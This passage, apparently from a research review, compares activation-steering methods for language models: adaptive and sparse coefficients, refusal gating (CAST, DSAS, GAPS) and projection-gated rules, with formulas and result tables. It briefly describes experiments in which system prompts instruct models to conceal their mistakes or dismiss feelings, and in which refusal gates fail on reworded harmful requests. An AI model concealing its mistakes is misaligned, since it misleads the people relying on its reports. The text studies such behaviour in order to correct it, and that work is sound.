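| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.78 (3.37) | 0.79 (3.21) | 0.59 (3.96) | 0.05 (2.71) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.63 (6.20) | 0.73 (5.80) | 0.72 (4.10) | 0.17 (4.11) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 (7.87) | 0.86 (6.06) | 0.24 (4.23) | 0.02 (4.16) |
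| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.99 (4.39) | 0.98 (3.54) | 0.68 (3.14) | −0.33 (2.81) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 (5.39) | 0.75 (5.00) | 0.68 (3.87) | 0.40 (3.68) |

On refusal, the adaptive method did worse than the fixed coefficient in four of the six models. The fixed coefficient had at least as much effect at lower perplexity in the first three models, and nearly the same effect at lower perplexity in Qwen-2.5-7B. On rewards, the adaptive method did better, with the same effect at lower perplexity in Gemma-2-2B and four times the effect at the same perplexity in Llama-3.2-1B.

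The fixed coefficients may simply have been too low for the rewards task. In Gemma-2-2B, the adaptive coefficient averaged 0.33 over layers and tokens on that task, compared with 0.08 for a fixed coefficient of 1. On refusal, it averaged only 0.12. The adaptive method seems to have adjusted its strength to the task without any tuning, which is useful. Vogels and colleagues would need to test fixed coefficients of 3 or 4 as well to find out whether it also improves the trade-off on rewards.

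A third method in the comparison produced degraded text when it was tuned on one task and used on another. Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), which Hedström and colleagues designed mainly for classification, adapts its strength to each activation but depends on a threshold. Vogels and colleagues set that threshold on a spam-text detection task. When they used MERA for open-ended refusal, perplexity reached 27.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, and one answer from Gemma-2-2B broke down into repetitions of the word "here". Vogels and colleagues attribute the collapse to strong pushes that accumulate over layers and tokens, which is hard to detect in a test with one output token.

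In-Distribution Steering limits activations only along the directions that PCA keeps, so steering could push an activation far outside its normal range in other directions without violating the constraint. The limit is also based on the last tokens of prompts, although the method applies it to every token. Setting ε to 95 per cent is also a choice of steering strength, because raising it slightly increased the steering effect.

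### Steering a random fraction of tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) keep the coefficient α constant and steer only some of the tokens. Their method, Bernoulli sparse steering, applies the vector to each token with probability p. They used directions from sparse autoencoders to make the output of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B less toxic, more fearful or sadder. For each model and task, they first steered every token and set α just below the point where perplexity and repetition began to rise sharply. They then lowered p without changing α.

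Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the fraction of tokens steered. The effect on behaviour did too, but not equally for all tasks. The table shows how much steering reduced the probability of toxic text and increased the probability of fearful text in Gemma-2 2B.

| p | Toxicity reduction | Fear gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
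| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering half the tokens achieved 90 per cent of the toxicity reduction at p = 0.9 but only 43 per cent of the fear gain. In Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95 per cent of the toxicity reduction from full steering. Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that steering every token is largely unnecessary.

However, lowering p at a constant α also lowers the total push. The effect of α levelled off in their full-steering sweeps, so a smaller α on every token might also have kept most of the toxicity reduction and produced better text. They found that the best α tends to rise as p falls, and they describe the two settings as substitutes for producing the same behaviour. This would be expected if sparse steering mostly weakens the push without improving the trade-off between toxicity reduction and text quality.

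The quadratic law for small pushes even suggests that random steering could be worse than steering every token. If a push of α causes kα² of degradation per token, steering a random fraction p of tokens causes pkα² on average. Spreading the same total push over every token means using pα on each, which causes only p²kα². With p = 0.5, random steering causes twice as much degradation for the same average push. But the law covers only one prediction at a time. In a long answer, a few steered tokens may set a tone that the model continues by itself, which could make sparse steering more efficient than this calculation implies.

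Eshraghi and colleagues claim better fluency at a matched change in behaviour, but their main comparison matches α. A direct test would be to lower α under full steering until its toxicity reduction equals that of p = 0.5, then compare perplexity and repetition. Repeating the comparison without their other safeguards would also help, because in all the main experiments they restored the norm of each activation, limited its projection on the steering direction and penalised repeated tokens. In one test, these measures cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third.

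In another experiment, a single random draw decided whether to steer all of the first 32 or 64 tokens. For Gemma, steering 27 per cent of tokens this way reduced toxicity by 0.230, while steering a random 29 per cent reduced it by 0.193. Steering random tokens worked better at some other settings, so the results don't establish that most of the steering should be applied to early tokens.

### Learning a strength for each token

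Heyman and Vandeputte let the model's own response to instructions determine where to steer. They compare the activations for the same answer with and without an instruction in the prompt, which shows how much the instruction changes each token's activation. They then train a small function to predict these changes. The steered activation is

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

where w, b and the direction z come from training, and α still sets the overall strength. The coefficient is zero for some tokens and large for others.

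This method outperformed other steering methods, especially when the comparison included only highly coherent answers, which is a stricter test than most. But training changes the vector's direction as well as its strength, so the gain may come partly from a better direction. Applying the learned vector z with one constant coefficient, and comparing the results at the same coherence, would show how much varying the coefficient between tokens adds.

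*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) publishes full curves of steering effect against output quality for an adaptive schedule, which varies the strength, and a uniform one. The difference was clearest in a model with 124 million parameters, where the adaptive schedule had an equal or greater effect at lower perplexity. Such curves are the right kind of evidence that varying the strength can improve the trade-off. But the study covers diffusion language models, which fill in a text over repeated passes instead of writing it from left to right, so the result may not carry over to the models used in most steering research.

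## Gating the vector by cosine similarity or projection

A fixed coefficient steers every prompt equally hard, including those that don't need steering, such as a request for a recipe. A gate decides for each prompt or token whether to steer, and sometimes how strongly. Some gates test whether a prompt concerns a particular subject, such as weapons, and add the vector only if it does. Others test whether an activation already has the desired property, such as honesty, and leave it unchanged if it does. For example, if a model is already about to refuse a question about weapons, a gate that tests for the subject still adds a refusal vector, while one that tests for refusal does not.

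### A condition checked once per prompt

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), for making models refuse harmful requests without refusing everything else. CAST uses two vectors. One is the behaviour vector v, an ordinary steering vector, here for refusal. Lee and colleagues built it by combining 100 everyday instructions with 100 pairs of opening words, each pair containing a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and a compliant reply ("Sure! Let me").

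The condition vector c represents what the prompt is about. For harmfulness, it was computed by contrasting 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset, using activations averaged over all the tokens of each prompt. Both vectors are the first principal component of the centred activations (the direction along which they vary most) instead of the difference of means.

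The steered activation is

h ← h + f( sim(h, proj_c h) ) · αv, where proj_c h = ((h · c)/(c · c)) c

Here sim is cosine similarity, and f is 1 if the score falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A search over the first half of the layers, many thresholds, and both directions of comparison (steering above θ or below it) finds the combination with the highest F1 score. F1 balances the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and coefficient for the behaviour vector by hand.

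CAST checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, it applies the behaviour vector uniformly to every later token. Otherwise, the model answers without steering. CAST therefore can't start steering if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer, and it can't stop steering once a refusal is under way.

The table shows refusal rates, in per cent, for four of the seven models they tested on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts.

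| Model | Harmful: unsteered | Harmful: no gate | Harmful: gate | Harmless: unsteered | Harmless: no gate | Harmless: gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

The gate kept most of the wanted refusals and removed nearly all the unwanted ones. But the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless prompts used to build the condition vector. Alpaca requests may also differ from the harmful ones in style and length, so a gate could do well on this test by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. The table also shows only how often the models refused, not how coherent their answers were.

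Lee and colleagues also combined conditions, for example to refuse prompts about hate speech or legal advice. They reversed the comparison to make a model refuse everything except one subject. The reversal worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differed more in meaning from the other subjects.

### The missing sign

The projection of h onto c points either along c or directly against it, whichever is closer to h. Its cosine similarity with h is therefore never negative:

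sim(h, proj_c h) = |h · c| / (‖h‖ ‖c‖) = |cos(h, c)|

The score measures how closely an activation lies along the line through c, but not whether it points along c or opposite to it. For example, a gate that opens when the score exceeds 0.05 could be applied to three activations of norm 100.

| Activation | Projection on c | cos(h, c) | Score | Gate | Gate using the signed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
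| A | 12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Open | Open |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Closed | Closed |
| C | −12 | −0.12 | 0.12 | Open | Closed |

The gate opens for both A and C, even though they lie on opposite sides. Reversing the comparison doesn't separate them either, because the gate then opens only for B.

In practice, Lee and colleagues use sim(h, tanh(proj_c h)), applying tanh to each entry of the projection. h and −h still get the same score, because reversing h also reverses the projection and its tanh. Tanh barely changes small entries but squashes large ones towards 1 or −1, so the score depends partly on the activation's norm.

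Lee and colleagues do not discuss the sign of the cosine, but their settings suggest why the method works without it. In Hermes 2 Pro, the gate for harmful prompts opens when the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, so harmful prompts align less closely with the harmfulness direction than harmless ones do. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues subtract the mean activation when computing c but not when computing the score. The mean could then give both groups cosines of the same sign, for example −0.03 for harmful prompts and −0.07 for harmless ones. A gate that opens when the absolute value is below 0.05 would still separate them.

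The score fails when the two groups' cosines lie on opposite sides of zero. Cosines of 0.04 and −0.04 both give a score of 0.04, so no threshold on the score can separate them, although a threshold of zero on the signed cosine would. The search can avoid layers where this happens, but using the signed cosine is simpler. It requires checking which way c points, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

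Thresholds also have to be set for each model. Useful values were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in Zephyr. In the released code, the setting "smaller" means that the threshold is smaller than the score, so the gate opens when the score is above the threshold.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent and harder test. For each model tested, it starts with 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. Another language model then wrote 19 harmful variants of each request, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the original request, and the other five reused its harmful words in an innocent question.

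They ran the same refusal vector at the same strength with and without CAST's gate, so the comparison isolates the gate's effect well. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, of harmless neighbours not refused, and of MMLU questions answered correctly.

| Model | Steering | Harmful refused | Harmless not refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
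| Llama-3.1-8B | No gate | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | No gate | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |

CAST left MMLU almost unchanged, but the share of harmless neighbours refused rose from about 3 to 29 per cent in Llama and from about 1 to 23 per cent in Gemma. These figures also give a rough estimate of how often the gate opened. In Llama, steering without a gate cost 49.3 points on the harmless neighbours, and steering with one cost 26.3. If the vector affects the prompts that pass the gate about as much as the others, the gate opened for about 53 per cent of them. The same calculation for all four models in the main test gives these estimates:

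| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless neighbours | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 53% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76% | 51% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 22% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 31% | 3% |

The condition vector seems to detect partly a jailbreak's wording and form, and only partly its harmful intent. MMLU questions have neither that wording nor that form, so the gate mostly stays closed and the benchmark score doesn't reflect the damage from steering.

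A gate can also weaken the intended effect more than it reduces side effects. With the ungated vector, Llama-4-Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters, still answered 94.5 per cent of harmless neighbours. CAST barely changed that figure, raising it to 94.6 per cent, but cut refusals of harmful prompts from 62.5 to 44.6 per cent.

Canesse and colleagues tested two other adaptive methods. AlphaSteer learns a matrix that turns harmful activations into a push toward refusal and ordinary ones into almost no push. AdaSteer sets the strengths of two vectors for each prompt. Averaged over the four smaller models, both methods led to more refusals of harmful prompts and fewer refusals of harmless neighbours than CAST did. But they build their refusal vectors differently, so the gain may not come only from varying the strength. AlphaSteer also lowered the MMLU scores of Mistral and Gemma by about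 10 points, while CAST lowered them by about 1 point or less.

### A strength for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the single yes-or-no decision with a number between 0 and 1 for every token at every steered layer. Their method, known as DSAS and developed partly at Apple, gets this number from a logistic regression:

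g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(θ · h + b)})

h ← (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

In these formulas, θ and b are the weights of the regression, and T is any steering rule. For ordinary addition, T(h) = h + αv, and the update becomes h + g(h)αv. If αv has length 50, tokens with g of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98 get pushes of length 1, 25 and 49.

The regression is trained to distinguish texts with the unwanted behaviour from a control set of texts that steering should leave alone. The control set can differ from the positive examples used to build the steering vector. If the aim is to make a model refuse in a certain way, the positive examples are refusals, but the gate must also protect ordinary answers. CAST's harmless prompts serve a similar purpose, and in both methods the gate protects only texts that resemble its harmless examples.

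It is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic, so Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train the regression on activations averaged over each text, but apply it to single tokens. If a layer hardly represents the behaviour, g stays near 0.5 and the layer steers everything at about half strength, so they suggest skipping layers where the regression is inaccurate. The gate also limits how much steering accumulates across layers, because g falls once earlier layers have moved an activation away from the unwanted behaviour, and later layers then push it less.

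The DSAS paper reports less toxicity and better preserved performance than with CAST, but a later comparison by other researchers found little difference. With similar limits on the loss of capability, 3.5 per cent of Gemma 3 4B's continuations were toxic with DSAS and 3.7 per cent with CAST. For Qwen3 1.7B, the figures were 4.1 per cent with DSAS and 3.6 per cent with CAST.

### A gate for each dimension

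That comparison comes from Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*. They argue that even when a gate should open, adding the whole vector changes many dimensions of the activation for no benefit. They therefore add two gates for each dimension d.

The separability gate is fixed in advance. It keeps a dimension only if its values differ reliably between the unwanted and wanted examples. To measure this, Fereidouni and colleagues compute A, the probability that a random unwanted example has a higher value than a random wanted one. A is 0.5 if the dimension carries no information about the behaviour. The gate keeps the dimension if

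|A − 0.5| > 7 √( (N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12 N₁N₂) )

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of examples. The square root is the standard deviation of A when the dimension carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, it is about 0.015, so the gate keeps dimensions with A below 0.39 or above 0.61.

The posterior gate works at every generation step. It models each dimension's values in the two sets of examples as two bell curves and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted curve. Suppose the curves are equally wide, with means of 2 for toxic text and 0 for other text. A value of 1.4 gets the push and a value of 0.6 does not, because the curves cross at 1. With 1 for open and 0 for closed, each dimension changes by

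h_d ← h_d + α · g(h) · separability_d · posterior_d · v_d

where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS. The table shows the effect of adding these gates to CAST. For toxicity, it gives the percentage of toxic continuations. For removing a concept such as "baby" or "football", it gives the remaining mentions as a percentage of the unsteered level.

| Method | Toxicity, Gemma 3 4B | Toxicity, Qwen3 1.7B | Concepts, Gemma 3 4B | Concepts, Qwen3 1.7B |
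|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 100 |
| CAST | 3.7 | 3.6 | 65 | 67 |
| CAST and separability | 2.8 | 3.2 | 70 | 62 |
| CAST and posterior | 3.1 | 2.2 | 46 | 62 |
| CAST and both | 2.1 | 2.1 | 49 | 61 |

Adding both gates to DSAS in Gemma cut toxicity further, from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Fereidouni and colleagues credit most of the gain to the posterior gate. The CAST results clearly support this for toxicity in Qwen and concepts in Gemma, but the separability gate helped slightly more with toxicity in Gemma.

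They swept α for every method and compared the curves, which is the right design because closing some dimensions also makes the push smaller. But they measured degradation on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions, where a good gate mostly stays closed. These scores can stay good even if α is large enough to garble the steered answers, and a toxicity classifier may well count garbled text as non-toxic. The results therefore show that the gates protect ordinary text at a given level of toxicity, but measuring how well the model writes when steering is on would take a coherence score for the steered continuations.

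### Steering only activations that fall short

Herbster and colleagues test whether a token's activation h already has the desired property. They take the unit steering vector s and a boundary m from a classifier that separates two classes, such as honest and dishonest answers. Both of their rules do not steer the token when its projection ρ = h · s is at or above m.

Below m, the target rule moves the token to a fixed projection:

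h ← h + (t − ρ)s, with t = μ₊ + ασ₊

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive examples' projections. The mirror rule instead reflects the token across the boundary:

h ← h + 2α(m − ρ)s

At α = 1 the token ends up as far above m as it was below, and a larger α takes it further.

Activation capping, another rule from 2026, sets a minimum projection τ and raises any token's projection that falls below τ to exactly τ. Researchers have used it along an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates a chat model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play.

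The table shows the final projections of three tokens under each rule. The negative examples have a mean projection of 0, the positive ones have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and m and τ are both 5.

| Rule | Start at −3 | Start at 4 | Start at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, α = 1 | 7 | 14 | 18 |
| Target, α = 1 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Mirror, α = 1 | 13 | 6 | 8 |
| Capping | 5 | 5 | 8 |

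The token that starts at 8 is already on the positive side, and only the fixed vector moves it. Near the boundary, the target rule changes abruptly, moving a token at 4.9 to 11 but leaving one at 5.1 where it is. The mirror rule moves the token at 4.9 only to 5.1, and capping moves it to 5.

Herbster and colleagues selected coefficients much larger than 1, using 3 or 4 for the mirror rule and 24 or 36 for the target rule. A target 36 standard deviations past the positive mean is extreme, although they compute the standard deviation from whole-response averages, which vary less than single tokens. The mirror rule's push is also large. If the boundary lies halfway between the classes, the rule moves a typical negative activation by α times the gap between them, exactly as far as a fixed vector with the same α.

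### Traits and coherence under a hostile prompt

Herbster and colleagues compared the rules with a fixed vector by using system prompts that told the model to conceal its mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, then steering it towards honesty or compassion. They tested 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotional prompts. Each table cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score, both out of 100.

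| Condition | Honesty, Llama-3.3-70B | Compassion, Llama-3.3-70B | Honesty, Qwen3.6-27B | Compassion, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, unsteered | 93, 95 | 81, 94 | 94, 95 | 83, 95 |
| Hostile prompt, unsteered | 24, 94 | 25, 88 | 31, 94 | 20, 91 |
| Fixed vector | 75, 89 | 78, 87 | 80, 93 | 71, 95 |
| Target rule | 77, 87 | 75, 91 | 66, 92 | 77, 95 |
| Mirror rule | 62, 89 | 71, 95 | 54, 93 | 78, 95 |

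The gated rules have no consistent advantage over the fixed vector. For honesty in Qwen, the fixed vector scored 14 points higher than the target rule and 26 higher than the mirror rule, with about the same coherence. For compassion in Qwen, the gated rules scored 6 or 7 points higher than the fixed vector at the same coherence. In Llama, the mirror rule gave less compassion than the fixed vector but better text, so a weaker fixed vector might have given the same result.

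All these results come from steering both the prompt and the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer in Llama, honesty reached just 38 to 42 across the three methods. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the hostile instruction before the model starts to write.

The fixed vector was more sensitive to its settings. For compassion in Llama, it worked best at layer 29, and coherence fell severely beyond layer 30 at high coefficients. In Qwen, the fixed vector was swept from 1 to 5, and coherence collapsed at the higher coefficients. Both gated rules stayed coherent throughout their sweeps, which ran from 0 to 36 for the target rule and from 1 to 4 for the mirror rule. A likely reason is that a gated rule stops pushing once the model's own text has crossed the boundary, whereas a fixed vector pushes every token, even when the answer is already compassionate.

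The gated rules still require a search for the right layer. The best layers were about a third of the way through Llama but halfway through Qwen. Once set up, the rules take little compute, and steering at one layer of Llama did not measurably slow generation.

### Ordinary tasks and the misplaced boundary

The gates helped more on tasks that needed no steering. With the compassion vector, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2 per cent to about 75 under the fixed vector, 78.3 under the target rule and 82.1 under the mirror rule.

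The gap between fixed and gated steering was larger when Herbster and colleagues steered Llama away from toxicity. They asked a judge to choose between steered and unsteered answers to ordinary AlpacaEval requests, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no loss in quality. The fixed vector's win rate was 37 per cent at α = 1 and 6 per cent at α = 3, the coefficient they selected for reducing toxicity. The gated rules' win rates stayed between 44 and 53 per cent at every coefficient tested.

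But for honesty in Llama, the target rule reduced MMLU accuracy to 65.8 per cent, lower than the roughly 69 per cent under the fixed vector. Herbster and colleagues traced this to the many tokens in neutral text, such as the benchmark questions, whose projections were near or below the boundary. The rule treated these tokens as dishonest and steered them.

The mirror rule did better, with 78.9 per cent, because it barely moves a neutral token just below the boundary, whereas the target rule moves that token all the way to the target, 36 standard deviations past the positive mean. In Qwen, where this problem did not arise, the target rule lost only 0.6 points on MMLU when steering for honesty.

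The failure comes from how they set the boundary. Training a classifier only on honest and dishonest answers gives it no basis for putting a chemistry question on the honest side. Before using such a gate, practitioners should run ordinary text through the model and count how many tokens fall below the boundary. If many do, they could lower the boundary, or train the classifier with neutral text on the protected side, as DSAS does with its control set.

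### Repetition over long conversations

Herbster and colleagues also ran 20 honesty conversations of five turns each and 40 compassion conversations of ten turns each. One copy of the model played the user, and a steered copy played the assistant. In Llama, all three methods kept the trait high throughout.

Repetition grew as conversations got longer, even without steering, because there was more earlier text to repeat. The fixed vector increased it most, the target rule less, and the mirror rule least. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with the mirror rule reused sentences about as often as the unsteered model did under an honest prompt. Within single answers, all three methods kept repeated four-token phrases below 5 per cent.

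With the fixed vector, output degraded more in the compassion conversations. The share of repeated phrases within an answer rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent by the ninth turn, and coherence declined over the ten turns. Repetition rose less under the target rule and stayed stable under the mirror rule.

These conversations are the best evidence that testing each token can help even when the prompt calls for steering. After several compassionate turns, an assistant needs less steering, and the gated rules can leave many of its tokens unsteered. But in the single-answer tests on Llama, the fixed vector had a stronger effect than the mirror rule, by 7 points for compassion and 13 for honesty. Some of the extra repetition may therefore come from stronger steering, and a run with a smaller fixed coefficient would show how much.

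### What a gate leaves unchanged

A gate can avoid steering inputs that don't need it, or it can improve the balance between behaviour and text quality on inputs that do. A yes-or-no gate on the whole prompt can only do the first, because every prompt it selects for steering still gets the same vector at the same strength.

Suppose 10 per cent of prompts need steering, and the vector lowers coherence from 92 to 80. Without a gate, average coherence is 80. With a perfect gate, the average is 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8, but the steered answers still score 80. If someone raises α until those answers score 50, the average is 87.8, still well above the ungated 80. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a large drop in coherence in the answers that steering was meant to improve.

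A gate may still indirectly help the answers it steers. Someone who kept α low to protect ordinary prompts can raise it once the gate protects them, which strengthens the behaviour on the prompts where it is wanted. The trade-off between trait and coherence on those prompts stays the same, so raising α helps only if it was below the best value for them.

Rules that vary the steering strength from token to token, or drop some dimensions of the vector, could change the tradeoff between steering effect and coherence. Testing this requires prompts that all need steering, coherence scores for the steered answers, and a full sweep of the fixed coefficient for comparison. Herbster and colleagues' tests on hostile prompts meet the first two conditions, and the gated rules did better than the fixed vector on some of these prompts and worse on others.
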